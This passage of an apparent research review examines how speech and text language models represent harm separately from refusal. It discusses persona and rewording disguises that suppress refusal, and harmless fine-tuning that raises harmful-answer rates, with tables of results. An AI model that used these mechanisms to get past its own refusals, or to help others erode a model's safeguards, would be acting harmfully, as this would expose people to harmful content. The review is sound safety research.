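When the model wrongly answered a harmful request, its internal representation at the end of the request was still closer to those of harmful requests, but at the end of the full prompt it was closer to those of requests the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. So the earlier position seems to represent harm and the later one the decision to refuse.

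The difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the earlier position gives a harmfulness direction, and the later position gives the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The table shows their examples.

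| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example is ambiguous evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word of refusal. The bomb example is clearer, because adding the refusal direction made the model deny that the request could cause harm. The direction therefore seems to make refusal words more likely whatever the model's judgement. A reader raised a similar concern in the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the researchers agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words rather than a real decision to decline.

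In their ablation experiments on speech, Foo and Lee computed their direction at the last position before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal for refusal rather than harm. Qwen2.5-Omni also refused every harmful request in Foo and Lee's test, so they had no answered harmful requests with which to separate the two signals.

### Attacks that hide harm and attacks that block refusal

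*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later found both kinds of failure in a text model, Llama-3.1-8B. It measured the model's harmfulness and refusal signals on disguised harmful requests that had succeeded. Asking the model to play a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, while disguising the request as code lowered both.

Rewording the request lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. This doesn't fit the paper's broader claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. It also means a high projection onto that direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

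Chua and colleagues found that, for the persona and reworded requests, a harmfulness signal reappeared strongly while the model wrote its first 32 tokens, too late to prevent the answer. But they computed this signal by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may reflect the words the model was writing rather than a judgement about the request.

A model may correctly judge that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal in the text model OLMo drew on a single harm-related dimension, while the model's moral judgements drew on a wider set. A model could therefore represent much of what is wrong with a request in dimensions that don't affect whether it refuses.

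### Fine-tuning on harmless speech

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also ran the café-noise test described earlier, fine-tuned three speech models on harmless spoken questions and answers. They trained only the backbone and left the encoders frozen. The models then gave harmful answers much more often. The researchers conclude that the models still detected harm but had stopped refusing.

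For each harmless recording $i$, they measured the cosine distance $d$ to every harmful recording $j$ and kept the smallest:

$$d_{\min}(i) = \min_j d(i, j)$$

They then trained on the recordings with the smallest distances. They measured distance by the meaning of the transcript, by sound, or by Whisper's vectors, which mix meaning and sound. Even the closest recordings were harmless. One was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed.

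The table shows the percentage of spoken AdvBench requests that drew harmful answers after training on a quarter of one set of factual questions.

| Model | Before training | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Closest in both (Whisper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 30.1 |

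In Kimi-Audio, similarity in meaning reduced safety the most. In Qwen2.5-Omni, similarity in sound reduced safety more than similarity in meaning did, while in Audio Flamingo 3, similarity in sound made the model safer. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' designs. Kimi-Audio converts part of its input into discrete units that keep content and lose details of the voice, Audio Flamingo 3 compresses its encoder's output in a projector, and Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output on almost unchanged.

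The ranking is less stable than this explanation suggests. When the researchers trained on three quarters of the questions, random selection did more damage to Kimi-Audio (32.7%) than selection by meaning (16.9%), while selection by meaning became the most damaging choice for Audio Flamingo 3 (32.1%). The damage is also hard to compare between models, because the researchers trained Kimi-Audio with ten times the learning rate of Audio Flamingo 3 and for five passes through the data instead of three.

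Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the quarter of spoken questions closest in meaning raised its harmful answers to 20.2%, but training it on written transcripts of the same questions lowered them to 2.1%. The model's average projection onto a refusal direction at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after the audio training, and to 8 after audio training on three quarters of the data. It stayed near its original level after training on the transcripts.

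Fine-tuning the backbone on speech therefore weakened its refusal of harmful spoken requests, while fine-tuning it on the same content in writing did not. Roh and colleagues suggest that the projector places speech in a region far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. They tested the fine-tuned models only on spoken harmful requests. Evidence that the text-trained model had also begun to answer written ones would strengthen the case that each kind of training mainly affects its own kind of input.

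### Whether the fine-tuned models still detect harm

Freezing the encoder guarantees less than Roh and colleagues' conclusion needs. Let $\mathbf{z}(a)$ be the vectors that reach the backbone from recording $a$, and $B_\theta$ the backbone with parameters $\theta$. Fine-tuning changes the activations from

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{before}} = B_{\theta}(\mathbf{z}(a)) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{after}} = B_{\theta'}(\mathbf{z}(a))$$

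The input $\mathbf{z}(a)$ stays the same, so the backbone still receives the information needed to recognise harm. But training changed the backbone, so it may no longer use that information to recognise harm. Fine-tuning a text model also leaves the words of a written prompt unchanged, which doesn't prove that the model still recognises harm.

The appendix does not directly test whether the model detects harm. Its refusal direction is the average activation for harmful requests that the original model refused, minus the average for harmful requests that it answered. Because both groups consist of harmful requests, the subtraction removes most of the activation associated with harmfulness itself. A fall in the projection onto this direction is therefore evidence about refusal, but provides little evidence about whether the model recognises harm.

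For Qwen2.5-Omni, even the refusal measurement is fragile. The original model refused 519 of the 520 requests, so the second "average" is a single request, and the direction includes whatever was unusual about its topic and wording. If individual activations vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ along some axis, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{refused}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{answered}}}}$$

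This is about $1.00\,\sigma$ for Qwen2.5-Omni and $0.16\,\sigma$ for Audio Flamingo 3, which answered 40 requests.

The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni also conflict with the paper's description. Roh and colleagues report that text training suppressed refusal more deeply than audio training, which matches the higher rate of harmful answers after text training (16.4% against 9.4%). But at layer 26 the projection fell from about 310 to 42 after text training and to 37 after audio training, so audio training produced the slightly larger drop.

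Roh and colleagues contrast their result with text models, in which they say fine-tuning overwrites both detection and refusal. But Zhao and colleagues found that training text models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their harmfulness signal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a larger change in models that write code, where harmful fine-tuning rotated harm-related directions by an average of 54.4°. A model may still represent harm after such a rotation, but a probe fitted to the original direction would pick up only 58% (cos 54.4°) of a signal of the same strength. Whether recognition survives fine-tuning is therefore unsettled even for text models, and a fair test would refit the harmfulness direction after training.

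### Restoring refusal with a written instruction

Refusal was easy to restore after fine-tuning, which is the best evidence that the models could still recognise harm. Roh and colleagues gave one fine-tuned version of each model a written instruction to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. The table shows the percentage of spoken requests that received harmful answers, on AdvBench and on a broader set called SafetyBench.

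| Model | AdvBench, without → with instruction | SafetyBench, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.6 → 0.0 | 17.8 → 0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.4 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.1 → 0.6 | 24.9 → 5.9 |

The instruction doesn't identify which requests are harmful, so a model that refuses only those must identify them itself. But Roh and colleagues report no test of harmless requests with the instruction, and a model that refused everything would also score zero. They also didn't apply the instruction to the most damaged version of Kimi-Audio, which gave harmful answers 87.1% of the time.

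Even selective refusal might not show that the model had recognised the harm in the requests it answered without the instruction, because the instruction may prompt the backbone to judge requests it would otherwise answer without checking for harm. In that case, selective refusal would show only that the model can still recognise harm when told to look for it.

A separate experiment offers limited evidence that a model can recognise a harmful request without such an instruction. After fine-tuning on data with written-out reasoning, Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply with a harmful request but stopped doing so during its reasoning. Harmful answers rose very little after this training, so we can learn little from this example about the models that stopped refusing.

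### Asking whether a request is unsafe

*VoxSafeBench* tests the effect of delivery more directly, because its models kept the same weights throughout. Wang and colleagues asked each model whether a request was unsafe, and separately recorded whether the model refused it. The table gives the percentages for clean and then varied speech on the Chinese requests, where varied speech had lowered refusal in every model.

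| Model | Called unsafe | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.3 → 94.9 | 88.1 → 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2 → 95.9 | 93.5 → 91.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 82.4 → 82.0 | 97.2 → 94.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.8 → 97.9 | 97.8 → 97.4 |
| MiMo-Audio | 83.4 → 75.9 | 92.4 → 91.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.3 → 40.8 | 96.3 → 95.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash must sometimes have answered requests that it could identify as unsafe. The share of requests it called unsafe but did not refuse is at least $U - R$, where $U$ is the share it called unsafe and $R$ is the share it refused. This minimum is about 9.2% for clean speech and 10.2% for varied speech, so most of the gap between $U$ and $R$ was already present with clean speech.

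GPT-4o-Audio's refusal rate fell by 2.5 points while its recognition rate hardly changed, which would be expected if delivery affected only refusal. In both Gemini models, recognition also fell, so lost recognition could explain part of the drop in refusal. This remains unclear because the published rates don't show whether the requests a model stopped refusing were the same ones it stopped calling unsafe.

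Asking a model whether a request is unsafe is an imperfect test of whether it recognises harm. Kimi-Audio refused 96.3% of the clean requests but called only 30.3% of them unsafe. Wang and colleagues suggest that some models interpret "unsafe" more narrowly than "should refuse", or fail to answer in the required format. Every request in the test was also harmful, so a model that always said yes would score 100%. Like the written instruction, the question itself directs the model's attention to harm.

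### Changed weights and changed voices

Fine-tuning is an imperfect analogy for speaking angrily, because it changes how the backbone turns recognition into refusal, whereas a change of voice alters only the backbone's input.

Suppose the refusal signal $q$ depends on the harmfulness signal $H$ and on the delivery $D$:

$$q = wH + uD$$

Suppose also that $H$ is 6, $w$ is 1, $D$ is zero for a plain voice, and the model refuses when $q$ is above 4. Fine-tuning could halve $w$, which would reduce $q$ from 6 to 3 without changing $H$. An angry voice can't change $w$, so it must lower $q$ either by lowering $H$, which means the model recognises less harm, or by changing $D$. If $u$ is −1 and anger sets $D$ to 3, $q$ again falls to 3 while $H$ stays at 6.

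The second route requires delivery to affect refusal separately from the model's judgement of harm, and nobody has shown this in a speech model. Roh and colleagues' results can't show it, because changing $w$ would produce the same failure even if $u$ were zero.

Disguised text requests are a closer comparison to edited speech, because both change the input and not the model's weights. Disguising a request can lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. However, the disguise changes the words of the request, which stay the same in edited speech.

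### Measuring both signals in the same request

A direct test would play a model plain and edited recordings of the same request, then measure the harmfulness signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the last position before the reply. No published study appears to have done this.

The end of a request is harder to define in speech than in text. The last audio vector may represent silence or background noise, so an edit could change it without affecting whether the model classifies the request as harmful. Researchers could try several positions on plain speech and keep one where the vectors for harmful requests that the model answered still group with those for harmful requests it refused. They could then repeat the "Certainly" or "No" test with spoken requests to check that the harmfulness direction, unlike the refusal direction, changes the model's judgement.

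The harmfulness direction also needs testing on new topics and wording. Zhao and colleagues found that it varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of an open text model, warns that such directions can score well by picking up superficial features of the wording.

As in the earlier tests, harmless requests must go through the same edits. For each signal, let $\Delta$ be its value for the edited recording minus its value for the plain one. The quantity of interest is

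$$L = \overline{\Delta}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{\Delta}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Suppose an angry voice lowers the average harmfulness signal from 8 to 7 for harmful requests and from 2 to 1 for harmless ones. The gap stays at 6, so $L$ is zero and the model separates the two groups as well as before. If the refusal signal falls from 6 to 3 for harmful requests and stays at 1 for harmless ones, its gap shrinks from 5 to 2 and $L$ is −3. The model would still recognise harmful requests but have a weaker tendency to refuse them.

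| Harmfulness signal, relative to harmless requests | Refusal signal, relative to harmless requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Falls | Delivery weakens refusal but not recognition |
| Falls | Falls | Delivery makes the harm harder to recognise |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | A general shift toward answering, a failure during the reply, or a cause that these directions miss |

One way to test this explanation would be to restore the harmfulness and refusal signals, one at a time, to their plain-speech values, as proposed earlier for the refusal direction alone. If anger keeps the model from recognising the harm, restoring the harmfulness signal should also bring back the refusal signal. If anger affects refusal in some other way, the harmfulness signal will already be close to its plain-speech value, and only restoring the refusal signal should make the model refuse again.

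MiniCPM-o would again be a good model to start with, because it gave harmful answers to at least 70 of the 520 requests in the emotion study when they were spoken in a strongly angry voice but not in a plain one. Requests that it refused in both voices would serve as a comparison. If a signal fell just as far for those requests, the drop could not by itself explain the failures.
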